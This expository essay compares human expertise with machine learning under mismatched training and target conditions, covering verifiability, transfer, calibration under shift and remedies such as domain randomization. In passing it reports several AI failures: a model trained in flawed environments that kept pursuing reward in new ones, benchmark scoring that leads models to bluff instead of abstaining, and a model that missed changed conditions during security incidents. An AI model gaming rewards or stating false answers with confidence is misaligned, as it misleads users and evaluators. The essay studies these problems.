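Efficiency and reward have clear counterparts in Kahneman and Klein's conditions, which require long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. People can seldom reset their environment, however. An emergency doctor can't go back and try a different treatment on the same patient, and the manager with the mentors couldn't rerun the year with different hires. A program in a resettable environment can return to the same starting point and try the action it rejected, which would remove much of the problem of seeing the results of only one choice. But most resettable environments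 are artificial, so they may differ from T.

Wei calls his rule a law but gives no measurements. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of these were easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he says, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so few well-known benchmarks test the tasks on which he predicts slow progress. His stronger claim, that AI will solve every easily verified task that is possible to solve, is also hard to disprove, since an unsolved task may turn out to be impossible.

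Recent mathematics fits the law well. In October 2026, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* described how dozens of AI agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. AI has also settled questions that had been open for decades. In December, Anthropic published a counterexample, found by one of its internal models, that resolves the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

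Mathematicians are on Shanteau's list of real experts, so mathematics is a field where both people and machines succeed. But research mathematics is not kind in Epstein's sense, because the patterns that solved old problems may not solve the next one, and nobody knows the answer to an open problem in advance. The oncologist's contrast with Jeopardy leaves out the possibility that people can recognize an answer they couldn't find.

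This kind of check can also be applied directly to the target. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that searches for better solutions to a given problem. In discussing it, Wei observes that the training case and the test case can be the same for an unsolved scientific problem. Developers usually worry about whether a model's success will carry over from L to T, but when T is a single problem and the check is reliable, they need only a correct solution to that problem, whether or not the system could solve others.

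The check is usually less complete for software. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* reports that AI now seems able to do some programming tasks that would take people weeks, and that these tasks are very precisely specified. It lists harder tasks as still open, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) as good as those in common use. It also notes that tasks that matter in the real world often have no short right answer, as with the office tasks that Epoch's staff graded by hand.

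### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

If training on mathematics and code also improved performance on other work, the lack of an automatic check would matter less. Two experiments from 2025 suggest that the gains partly transfer.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning-tuned models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Most models that had improved at mathematics did not make similar gains in other areas. The researchers then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, varying only the training method. Versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, also improved in other areas, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities.

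The second experiment, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, used 92,000 problems with checkable answers from six areas. The model improved readily at mathematics, coding and science even when the training problems came from a different area, but to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, it needed training problems from the same area. The researchers link this difference to how much of each subject the model had met in its earlier training on text, which suggests that rewards in one area partly bring out skills a model already has in others.

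Both experiments used models that are small by current standards and measured transfer mainly with tests that have definite answers. Such tests are hard to avoid, because a study of transfer needs some way to grade the result. But the experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether practice on proofs would make a model better at tasks such as planning a company's strategy.

Behavior other than skill can also carry over to new environments. For example, the model that Qi and colleagues trained in flawed environments still pursued reward in new ones.

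### Ill-structured domains

Another objection to the shared-limit claim is that a domain can be varied without being wicked. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* borrows a definition from research on medical training, in which a domain is ill-structured if the same concept shows up very differently from case to case. Heart attacks vary in this way, as does competitive advantage in business, whereas the method for solving a quadratic equation is the same every time.

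In ill-structured domains, general principles are a poor guide, and experts reason by comparing a new case with parts of many old ones. A software engineer estimating how long a new feature will take can't apply a formula, because the state of the code, the difficulty of the feature and the knowledge of the team all vary. But the engineer eventually finds out how long each feature took, and after enough features can learn by comparing those times with a record of the estimates.

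Commoncog treats structure and kindness as separate properties. Emergency medicine has valid cues but poor feedback. A hospital could make the environment kinder by sending doctors their patients' outcomes and setting aside time to review old cases, but illness would remain just as varied.

The distinction matters for AI because machines can learn from far more cases than a person can. Commoncog, for example, places language between the two extremes because it has rules but its usage varies, and says it can be learned by studying grammar or, as toddlers do, from huge numbers of examples. Language models learn mainly from examples, and they now handle language very well. Epstein's sequence from chess to driving could therefore partly reflect how many cases each task requires. If so, more data would be enough to move AI along the sequence, but more data of the same kind won't help if the later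 tasks are wicked in Hogarth's sense.

Commoncog extends its objection to investing, where it suggests that decision journals and case studies might make learning kinder. That probably claims too much. If prices already reflect the available information, a careful journal will help an investor see sooner that there is no skill to learn, but it can't supply valid cues.

More cases also don't help when people disagree about what counts as a good result. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* (2025) distinguishes structured tasks, which have a single best solution, from unstructured ones, where the answer depends on individual preferences. Two patients with the same illness may reasonably choose different treatments, one to live longer and the other to avoid side effects. A program trained on a million such choices could predict what most patients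 want and still be wrong about the next patient. These tasks lack the first of Wei's five properties, and judging an expert's record on them requires deciding whose preferences count.

### Noise, missing feedback and mismatch

The word "wicked", as Epstein uses it, covers three causes of failure that affect people and machines differently.

| Cause | A human example | A machine example | Effect of more experience of the same kind |
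|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Long-range political forecasts | Formulas for job turnover that are often wrong | Performance rises to a ceiling and stays there |
| Missing feedback | Emergency doctors who don't learn how patients fared | Models trained only on patients whom doctors chose to test | The unseen outcomes stay unseen |
| Mismatch between L and T | Accountants working under a new tax law | Google Flu Trends during the swine flu | The learner becomes surer of an outdated lesson |

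*Range* mentions a study in which experienced accountants did worse than novices at applying a new tax law, because their experience was with the law it replaced.

Noise comes closest to being a limit that people and machines share. If 60 percent of applicants with a certain record succeed in a job, no person or machine that knows only that record can be right about more than 60 percent of them. But the limit depends on the information available, so a doctor who can see that a patient is frightened has a different limit from a program that reads only the blood results. Grove and colleagues' review also suggests that people usually fall further short of the limit than a formula does.

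Missing feedback stops both people and machines from learning, but people can often find a way to provide it. A proof checker helps both a mathematician and a program, though only the program can submit thousands of attempts in a day. When the check is slow, as with the diet of bison and broccoli, the program loses most of that advantage. Wei expects AI's abilities to have a "jagged edge", far ahead on tasks with quick checks and less so on others. Which tasks those are will change as people build new checks.

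When the learning setting (L) doesn't match the setting where the learning is applied, there is little reason to expect people and machines to fail together, because they rarely share the same L. The tumor detector that did badly at an unfamiliar hospital had learned from slides made elsewhere. A pathologist trained at that hospital would have faced no change, while one who moved there from abroad might have struggled with something the program handled easily. Human experts' poor record in a field is therefore a reasonable warning about AI if the outcomes are mostly chance, but if the experts failed because their experience came from the wrong place, we can infer almost nothing from it about a model whose training data came from somewhere else.

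## Does the learner notice that conditions have changed, and can it adapt?

A learner whose experience came from the wrong place can limit the damage by noticing early. Some changes are visible in the cases themselves. A pathologist who moves abroad may see at once that the slides are a different color. Other changes appear only in the results. When the waiter from Georgia takes his first order for a coke in Boston, it sounds the same as ever, so he can't tell from the order that the question he is about to ask will puzzle the customer. In distribution terms, a learner can in principle detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, but needs feedback to detect pure concept shift.

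### Why people assume that nothing has changed

The waiter knows that he has moved, but he doesn't think to ask whether people in Boston order drinks differently. People treat L and T as the same by default because it takes no thought. They also learn many lessons without noticing, so they may not know which conditions a lesson depends on. Kahneman and Klein add that an intuition usually comes to mind as a single answer, with no feeling that marks it as right or wrong, and that people often don't make the effort to check it.

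One of their examples is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but about half of the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard say 10 cents, as do about 90 percent at some less selective universities. Adding up the two prices would expose the mistake in seconds. Checking whether years of experience apply in a new place is much harder, so we should expect people to skip it even more often. Trusting intuition is still a reasonable default, since most intuitive judgments turn out well.

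Feedback doesn't always correct the default, as Kahneman's illusion of validity about officer candidates showed. Kahneman and Klein explain that people tend to feel sure when their information fits together, regardless of its quality. Flimsy, redundant evidence therefore produces too much confidence.

Suppose a manager thinks an applicant has a 50 percent chance of doing well, and that each referee's opinion is right 70 percent of the time. If three independent referees split two to one in the applicant's favor, the chance that the applicant will do well is 70 percent. If all three praise the applicant but are repeating what one former boss told them, the chance is also 70 percent, because the manager has heard only one independent opinion. But the second set of references will probably feel more convincing because they all agree.

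Evidence can still form a coherent story after conditions change. For example, a high test score, a warm reference and a good interview will fit together as well as they did last year, even if the applicant pool has changed and they no longer predict performance.

Fractionated expertise, which leaves a professional skilled at only some of a field's tasks, makes the problem worse. Kahneman and Klein give the example of financial analysts who can judge how well a company will do commercially but can't tell whether its stock is underpriced. Both judgments use the same facts, so an analyst can move from one to the other without any sign that their skill no longer applies. Outsiders also find it hard to see where the expertise ends.

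### Experts who notice

Klein had studied professionals who seemed less prone to this mistake, and he considers recognizing anomalies a mark of real expertise. Some physicians, for example, realize that a patient's symptoms don't fit any familiar category and deliberately search for the diagnosis. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to make judgments outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein note that these professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

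They reconcile this with the illusion of validity by distinguishing between two things an expert might have to detect. An expert spots an anomaly by comparing the case at hand with patterns in memory and seeing that it doesn't fit. To know whether to trust an intuition, the expert would have to detect where it came from, and even experts are bad at that.

If this is right, experts should be better at noticing unfamiliar cases than at noticing when a familiar sign has changed meaning. Some signs of infection in newborns are the opposite of the signs in adults, so a nurse who has just moved from an adult ward could misread a sign she knows well. Kahneman and Klein support Klein's view mainly with descriptions of expert work and give no figures for how often experts miss an anomaly.

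### Measuring confidence under shift

Many machine-learning models output a probability with each answer, so researchers can measure whether confidence falls when accuracy does. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in L and 100 in T, always with a confidence of either 90 or 60 percent:

| Setting | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
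|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 90% | 60 | 54 (90%) | 0 |
| L | 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0 |
| T | 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 points |
| T | 60% | 50 | 25 (50%) | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers. It is zero in L and 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15 in T. From L to T, the model's accuracy falls from 78 to 60 percent, but its average confidence falls only from 78 to 75 percent, so a user who relied on the confidence figures would see little sign that accuracy had dropped.

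A low calibration error doesn't make the confidence figures useful. A model that assigned 78 percent confidence to every answer would also have an error of zero in L, but its users couldn't tell which answers to check. Calibration also doesn't show that a model is right for good reasons. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a program that seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays but relied partly on the space above patients' shoulders, which differed between the two collections of images used to train it. Vandenburgh compares a correct answer from such a program to reading the right time from a stopped clock.

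*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard early study of calibration under shift. It tested image classifiers on photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, for every method of estimating confidence that the study tested.

One popular method, temperature scaling, adjusts a trained model's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out cases. It worked well on ordinary photographs and mildly distorted ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, it reduced the median calibration error across all the distortions from 0.127 to 0.049, but the error was still 0.18 or more for a quarter of them. On ad-click data with some of the inputs scrambled, it raised the median error from 0.097 to 0.113. The held-out cases come from L, so an adjustment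 based on them can be wrong for T.

Ensembles generally did best. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same data; this study used ten. If their predictions differ for an unfamiliar picture, the averaged prediction is less confident. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble's median error was 0.037, and a quarter of the distortions gave an error of 0.11 or more.

### How sure are language models?

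Language models can state their confidence in words. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88 percent, and their accuracy averaged 79 percent.

In one set, the models had to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and say how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. The researchers could calculate the true probability from official life tables. When the guess had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5 percent and the true probability was 92.0 percent. When it had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2 percent and the true probability was 9.6 percent.

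Confidence therefore fell by 46 percentage points while the chance of being right fell by 82. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A shift usually makes a task harder, so if confidence falls only about half as far as accuracy, a learner that was too cautious in L can be badly overconfident in T.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. On the life-expectancy questions, their confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Some newer models are also well calibrated on ordinary tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports median calibration errors of about 0.07 for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5. But *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated,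 and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models beat the study's human tester, though one person is a weak standard of comparison.

Part of the problem comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that this training harms calibration in openly available models. The models were also up to 26 percent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it was to be right reduced the overconfidence.

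Studies that change the subject or language of the questions largely repeat Ovadia and colleagues' finding. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes one calibration method that did well on questions like those used to set it up, but did worse than the model's raw probabilities when tested on a different set of mathematics questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state accurate confidence on mathematics problems, but the improvement only partly carried over to other subjects. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) identifies overconfidence as a small open model's main failure under shift.

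Even methods with a mathematical guarantee can fail in this way. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, say 90 percent of the time. The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the ones used for calibration. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that when the subject changes, the sets often miss the right answer more frequently than the chosen rate allows. Their remedy, which is related to importance weighting, gives more weight to the calibration questions closest to the new one.

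*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tests models in conditions closer to office work. Six leading models answered 41 questions about finance and insurance, first with only the relevant documents and then with a whole collection that included irrelevant ones. Their accuracy fell by between 4 and 18 percentage points. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The test is small, and several of its conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are graded, but the change is realistic because users rarely supply only the relevant documents, as benchmarks often do.

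### Scoring that rewards guessing

The way developers score models may encourage overconfidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues first made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Hallucinations are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact.

Some hallucinations come from the initial training on text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer a birthday that is missing from its training data. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate after this stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most benchmarks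 award no points for that answer.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If each correct answer earns one point and wrong answers have no penalty, a model that guesses can expect to score 64, with 36 wrong answers. If it admits ignorance on the other 40 questions, it scores 60 and makes no false statements. If each wrong answer loses three points, guessing lowers the expected score to 64 − 108 = −44, while admitting ignorance still earns 60.

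A tester can choose the penalty to suit the stakes. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model with probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of three points corresponds to *t* = 0.75, so it makes sense to answer only if the chance of being right is above 75 percent.

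Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of those answers wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

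Training or choosing models by such scores is reward misspecification, because a false answer and an honest "I don't know" get the same low score. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in exams. Students learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences, but developers judge models mainly by exam-like tests.

The arithmetic is indisputable, but how much of models' overconfidence it explains is less clear. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning. This suggests that the later training made calibration worse, but not that the scoring in particular was responsible. In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models how much credit they would get for abstaining. The models abstained more when the credit was higher, but when it was equivalent to a penalty of three or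 nine points for a wrong answer, all four would have scored higher by never answering. Either the models keep guessing out of habit when the rules change, or they misjudge how likely they are to be right.

### Learning after training

A learner that notices a problem still has to adapt. People keep learning at work, but only from the feedback they get, so an emergency doctor who never hears about a mistake may repeat it for years. Learning on the job can also introduce new errors, as in the hot stove effect.

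A language model usually has the same parameters throughout its deployment, so it learns nothing lasting from use. But it can use whatever is in its context, the text it receives before each response. If a customer in Boston corrects an ordering program, the program can get the rest of that customer's order right. The next customer's order starts with a fresh context, so a program that takes 1,000 "coke" orders a day could make the same mistake on every one. The restaurant chain can correct every copy of the program at once by adding one sentence about Boston to its instructions, whereas a human waiter who learns the same lesson doesn't change how his colleagues in other restaurants take orders.

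Stored notes can carry both lessons and mistakes from one task to the next. Accumulated context can also make a model less likely to notice that its situation differs from the one described in its instructions, as happened with Mythos 5 in Anthropic's security incidents.

Retraining changes the model's parameters and can draw on feedback from many users. But how much it helps depends on which outcomes developers can observe. The bank that lent only to type B applicants, for example, couldn't see whether other applicants would have repaid. An update can also overshoot, as it did with Google Flu Trends.

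Researchers are also trying to retrain models during use. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, built a system that updates a model only when incoming questions start to differ from earlier ones. It trained on 6 to 26 percent of the questions and didn't need people to supply correct answers. It reduced calibration error by 56 to 78 percent across four small models and four subjects.

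The system does detect change and adapt to it, to a limited extent. It improves the model's confidence estimates but doesn't supply missing knowledge. It starts training in response to changes in the inputs, so it wouldn't start if the questions stayed the same and only their answers changed.

With many deployed models, people have to notice that conditions have changed. Checking 50 orders would be enough to reveal the ordering program's trouble in Boston, but if staff check only one order in 20, it will take 1,000 orders to reach 50 checks. Kahneman and Klein say that people must supervise algorithms and watch for relevant changes in the environment, but they also cite evidence that operators become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. Months of good performance can therefore make supervisors less likely to notice when a program stops working.

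### Preparing for an unknown future

Monitoring and calibration work best when someone has an idea of what might go wrong. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025), Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues argue that machine learning largely neglects unforeseen kinds of events. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can express as a probability.

Ovadia and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits. Such a model divides 100 percent of its confidence among the ten digits, whatever the image shows. When the researchers used images that didn't contain digits, most of the methods still gave high-confidence answers. Well-chosen probabilities would not have helped much, because none of the ten digits was correct.

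Lehman and colleagues focus mainly on reinforcement learning. They argue that its mathematics rests on assumptions that leave out the unknown unknowns of a changing world, and that its agents often fail in situations nobody foresaw. For example, they considered it exceedingly ambitious to expect a self-driving system trained only in the United States to drive in Britain, though people make that switch without retraining. Evolution has no theory or mathematics of the future, yet it produces species that thrive in places their ancestors never encountered. Lehman and colleagues suggest that researchers look for the mechanisms behind this and build them into algorithms.

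These examples may make people and evolution look more adaptable than they are. An American who rents a car in London has almost certainly heard that the British drive on the left, and so already knows about the difference. And the invasive species we notice are those that survived the move, so judging evolution by them leaves out the species that died out.

The strongest reply to Lehman and colleagues is that a learner doesn't need a theory of the unknown if its training is broad and it adapts quickly. With broad training, fewer situations are new. CLIP, which was trained broadly, coped far better with sketches than an older model did, and a language model's training text is likely to include many descriptions of driving on the left. Quick adaptation helps with the situations that are still new. Eight months after the release of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra was doing well on the benchmark's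 unfamiliar games, which a system limited to situations it had met in training could not have done.

This reply is persuasive against the claim that machine learning produces only narrow systems, and much of the progress it relies on came after Lehman and colleagues wrote. It answers their main point less well. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are new, but each has rules that a player can discover and a goal they can reach. Training data, however broad, also stop at a certain date.

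Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions for six models. For advances made after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the successful method from four options 79 percent of the time. When asked whether a given advance would happen, it was right 49 percent of the time, while always answering no would have been right 57 percent of the time. The models were also substantially overconfident.

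The models also tended to predict advances too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4. That result is hard to interpret because the set includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Even an excellent forecaster would look too pessimistic on such a set, since it includes advances that came early but leaves out those still to come.

The models did only slightly worse, and on some tasks slightly better, on advances after their training data ended than on earlier ones, so the study also does not show that predicting beyond their training data was the main obstacle. Access to more information from before the cutoff improved their forecasts, so some of the failures came from not using what was already known. GPT-5.4 has also had several successors since.

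Adapting quickly is also not enough if the learner's first mistakes do serious harm. A player who loses a round of a game can try something else, but a self-driving car in Britain can't safely learn from a collision which side of the road to drive on. It needs the right training beforehand or a way to recognize that it should stop.

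## Can the learning setting be made to match the target?

Developers could train a self-driving car for Britain on simulated British roads before it drives on real ones. Psychologists have tried something similar with people. Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately building kind environments, and cite experiments on "simulated experience", in which people see repeated outcomes as well as reading about the odds.

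### Watching outcomes instead of reading about them

*Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011) gave people seven well-known probability problems to answer with and without a simulator that produced one outcome after another. A classic problem of this kind asks which of two hospitals, one with 45 births a day and the other with 15, has more days when over 60 percent of the babies are boys. The small hospital does, with about 15 percent of days compared with 7 percent at the large one, though many people expect no difference. Anyone who simulates a year of births will see roughly 55 such days at the small hospital and 25 at the large one, and can answer without knowing sampling theory.

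With the simulator, even participants who knew little statistics gave accurate answers, and many preferred it to a description. The same happened in a second experiment, where participants used regression results to make investment decisions. Experts need help too. In *The illusion of predictability* (2012), Soyer and Hogarth asked 257 academic economists to interpret regression results, and many ignored the scatter around the average. If an investment gains 10 percent on average with a standard deviation of 30, and returns follow a bell curve, it loses money 37 percent of the time. A list of 100 simulated returns would show about 37 losses, a risk that is easy to miss in a table of coefficients.

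Schulze and Hertwig (2022), in *Experiencing statistical information improves children’s and adults’ inferences*, compared reading statistical information with experiencing it. They tested 100 adults and 100 children aged 8 to 11. Half of each age group read problems that gave the information as probabilities. For the other half, an experimenter drew playing cards one at a time from a shuffled deck and laid them out in groups.

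| Share of correct answers | Adults, description | Adults, cards | Children, description | Children, cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a probability on new evidence | 18% | 79% | 3% | 53% |
| Judging two attributes together against each one alone | 48% | 95% | 19% | 84% |

An invented example of the first type shows why cards help. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a disease, and the test is positive for 80 percent of the ill and 20 percent of the healthy. In a deck of 100 cards, one per patient, the positive cards form two piles, 8 ill and 18 healthy, so a patient with a positive test has an 8 in 26 chance of being ill, or 31 percent.

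The people who saw the cards also answered in counts instead of probabilities, and the adults among them had an experimenter at the table, while the other adults worked alone. Rewriting percentages as counts helps by itself, by about 20 percentage points in a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017), so experience probably doesn't account for the whole improvement.

The deck also contained the same facts as the written problem. Simulated experience of this kind therefore helps people use information that somebody already has, but it doesn't correct a mismatch between L and T. If the information is wrong about T, the cards will be wrong too.

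Whether people act differently afterwards is less certain. Kaufmann and colleagues reported in 2013 that investors who drew possible returns from a simulator understood the chance of loss better than investors who read a description, and took more risk. Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff (2024), in *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?*, tried to reproduce this in four online studies with 3,804 people. In the first study, people who used the simulator put 53 percent of their money into a stock, compared with 52 percent for people who got no help.

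The second study deliberately created a wicked environment. In each period the stock had a 2 percent chance of losing about 70 percent of its value, which reduced its average return to 0.72 percent, below the 0.83 percent paid by a safe deposit. Someone who holds the stock for 20 periods has a two-in-three chance of never seeing the loss, since 0.98<sup>20</sup> is 0.67. Simulator users still invested 56 percent in the stock. The lowest figure, 40 percent, came from people who had invested for 20 periods and then read a description that gave the stock a lower expected return than the deposit. The description seems to have influenced them more than the draws did, although Lejarraga and colleagues conclude that the effect of all such tools could be limited. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* reviews research that includes simulated experience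 in health communication and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

Simulation looks more promising for events that ordinary experience leaves out. Hertwig and Wulff (2022), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, note that most residents of the danger zone around Vesuvius have never seen it erupt, because the last eruption was in 1944. Twenty years of living there without an eruption are an L that is missing eruptions, as in case C. Disaster training centers in Japan fill a similar gap with simulators that let people feel how quickly an earthquake develops. Another simulation taught South African lottery players their odds by having them roll dice. Winning was about as likely as rolling nine sixes at once, or 1 in 10 million. The people who built these two simulations already knew what was missing from ordinary experience.

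### Matching the remedy to the mismatch

Developers have their own ways of changing L, and each repairs a different fault.

| Remedy | Fault in L | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with randomized conditions | Some conditions in T never occur | A range that includes the real conditions |
| Randomized decisions | Earlier decisions hid some outcomes | Making some decisions that look wrong |
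| Training in several environments | A cue works in L but not elsewhere | Environments in which that cue varies |
| Graders with written criteria | No automatic feedback | Criteria that cover what matters |
| Practice on past events | Feedback takes too long | Events whose outcomes the model hasn't seen |

Importance weighting isn't in the table because it only changes how much each existing case counts. The remedies in the table add cases or feedback, or change what a model learns from them.

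### Robots and unrealistic simulators

Robots learn slowly and can break things, so developers often train them in simulation. A simulator that is too uniform causes the same problem as in the roadside detector trained on video-game images, which had learned to look for the one texture the game used. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues randomized the textures, lighting and camera positions in their simulated scenes so that no particular texture was a reliable cue. Although the pictures looked nothing like a real room, a detector trained only on them could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters.

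OpenAI extended this to physics in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). A robot hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another, and the simulator varied properties such as friction and the block's weight. On the real hand, a controller trained with this variation managed a median of 13 turns before failing, compared with zero for one trained without it.

The same project's controller could turn a ball in simulation but had trouble with a real one. OpenAI suspected that this was because it had not varied anything in the simulator that governs how objects roll. Rolling hardly matters for blocks, so the variation that worked for a block did not prepare the controller for a ball.

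Making every range wider is not a complete answer, because it leaves less practice in conditions like the real ones. If such conditions make up a share *s* of the simulated ones, then

failure rate in real conditions ≤ average failure rate in simulation / *s*

A controller that fails in only 0.5 percent of simulated attempts could still fail half the time on the real robot if only 1 percent of those attempts resemble reality, because all the failures could fall within that 1 percent. A controller with memory does better because it can estimate from its first few movements how slippery the block is and adjust.

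He, Gao and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *ASAP*. They trained a humanoid robot's movements in simulation, recorded what happened when the real robot tried them, and trained a second model to correct for the difference. They then continued training in the corrected simulator. This can capture effects that nobody identified in advance, but only if they show up in the recordings, so a robot that has only walked on dry floors will provide no data about wet ones.

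The same remedy can work for goals. In CoinRun, moving the coin in even a small share of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. This worked because the programmers knew which coincidence to remove.

### Paying for missing outcomes

A simulator is little help to a company that has never hired anyone with a low test score, because nobody knows how the simulated low scorers should perform, so the company has to hire some. In the earlier example, low scorers made up a quarter of applicants, and the success rate for the whole pool could have been anywhere from 45 to 70 percent. If the company hires 50 low scorers at random and 10 do well, the success rate for low scorers is about 20 percent, with a margin of error of 11 points. Because low scorers are only a quarter of the pool, the estimate for all applicants becomes 50 percent, give or take about 3 points.

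If each of the 50 takes the place of a middling scorer, who would have had a 50 percent chance of doing well, the company loses about 15 good workers. To halve the margin of error, it would have to make 200 such hires and lose about 60 good workers. The company also has to choose among the low scorers at random, because if a manager picked the most promising ones, the records would again be of people who had something other than their score to recommend them.

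A lender can do this continuously. If it approves a random one in 20 of the applicants it would normally reject, it can count each of those loans 20 times when it retrains its model, so that each also represents 19 applicants it turned down. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2020) argues for decision rules of this general kind, which give every applicant some chance of approval, over fixed cutoffs that determine what data the lender will ever see. The bank in the selective-labels example, which lent only to type B, would have needed only a few random loans to notice that type A repaid as well.

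Occasional random choices can lose much less reward than the mistake they prevent. In the bandit problem with payoff rates of 70 and 50 percent, an agent that chooses at random in 5 percent of rounds will pick the worse option in about 2.5 percent of all rounds once it has found the better one. Over 10,000 rounds, it loses about 50 points this way, whereas an agent stuck on the worse option loses about 2,000.

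Other decisions are too serious to randomize. A court can't release defendants at random to find out which are dangerous, and a doctor can't withhold a treatment known to work. It may be acceptable to randomize borderline cases, where informed people disagree about what to do, but researchers will then learn little about the cases on which everyone agrees. Randomization also covers only the cases people submit to it, as METR found when programmers held back tasks from its second experiment.

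### Looking for cues that hold everywhere

Sometimes L contains both the right cue and a misleading one that works better there. Developers can try to tell them apart by collecting data from several places and keeping only the relations that are the same in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for this in *Invariant Risk Minimization* and tested it on a problem designed to be difficult.

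In one experiment, a model had to sort handwritten digits into low and high. The researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a digit's shape could predict the label correctly at most 75 percent of the time. They also colored the digits so that color agreed with the label 90 percent of the time in one training environment, 80 percent in another, and 10 percent in the test. In the pooled training data, color was right 85 percent of the time, which made it a better predictor than shape. But color's reliability differed between the two training environments and shape's did not, so a method that relies only on stable relations should discard color. Such a method scored about 67 percent in the test, compared with about 17 percent for ordinary training.

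The success did not carry over well. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used seven image collections to compare ordinary training with methods designed for unfamiliar environments. With careful tuning of every method, none beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. On the colored digits, both ordinary training and invariant risk minimization scored only about 10 percent in the reversed environment when tuned without data from that environment.

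Tuning is a large part of the explanation. Every method has settings, and a developer without cases from T has to choose them by performance in L, where using color helps. The number of environments also matters. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that, for a simple class of models, the method can fail unless there are more environments than misleading features. Data from three hospitals may not expose ten peculiarities of their scanners, and no one can know in advance how many there are.

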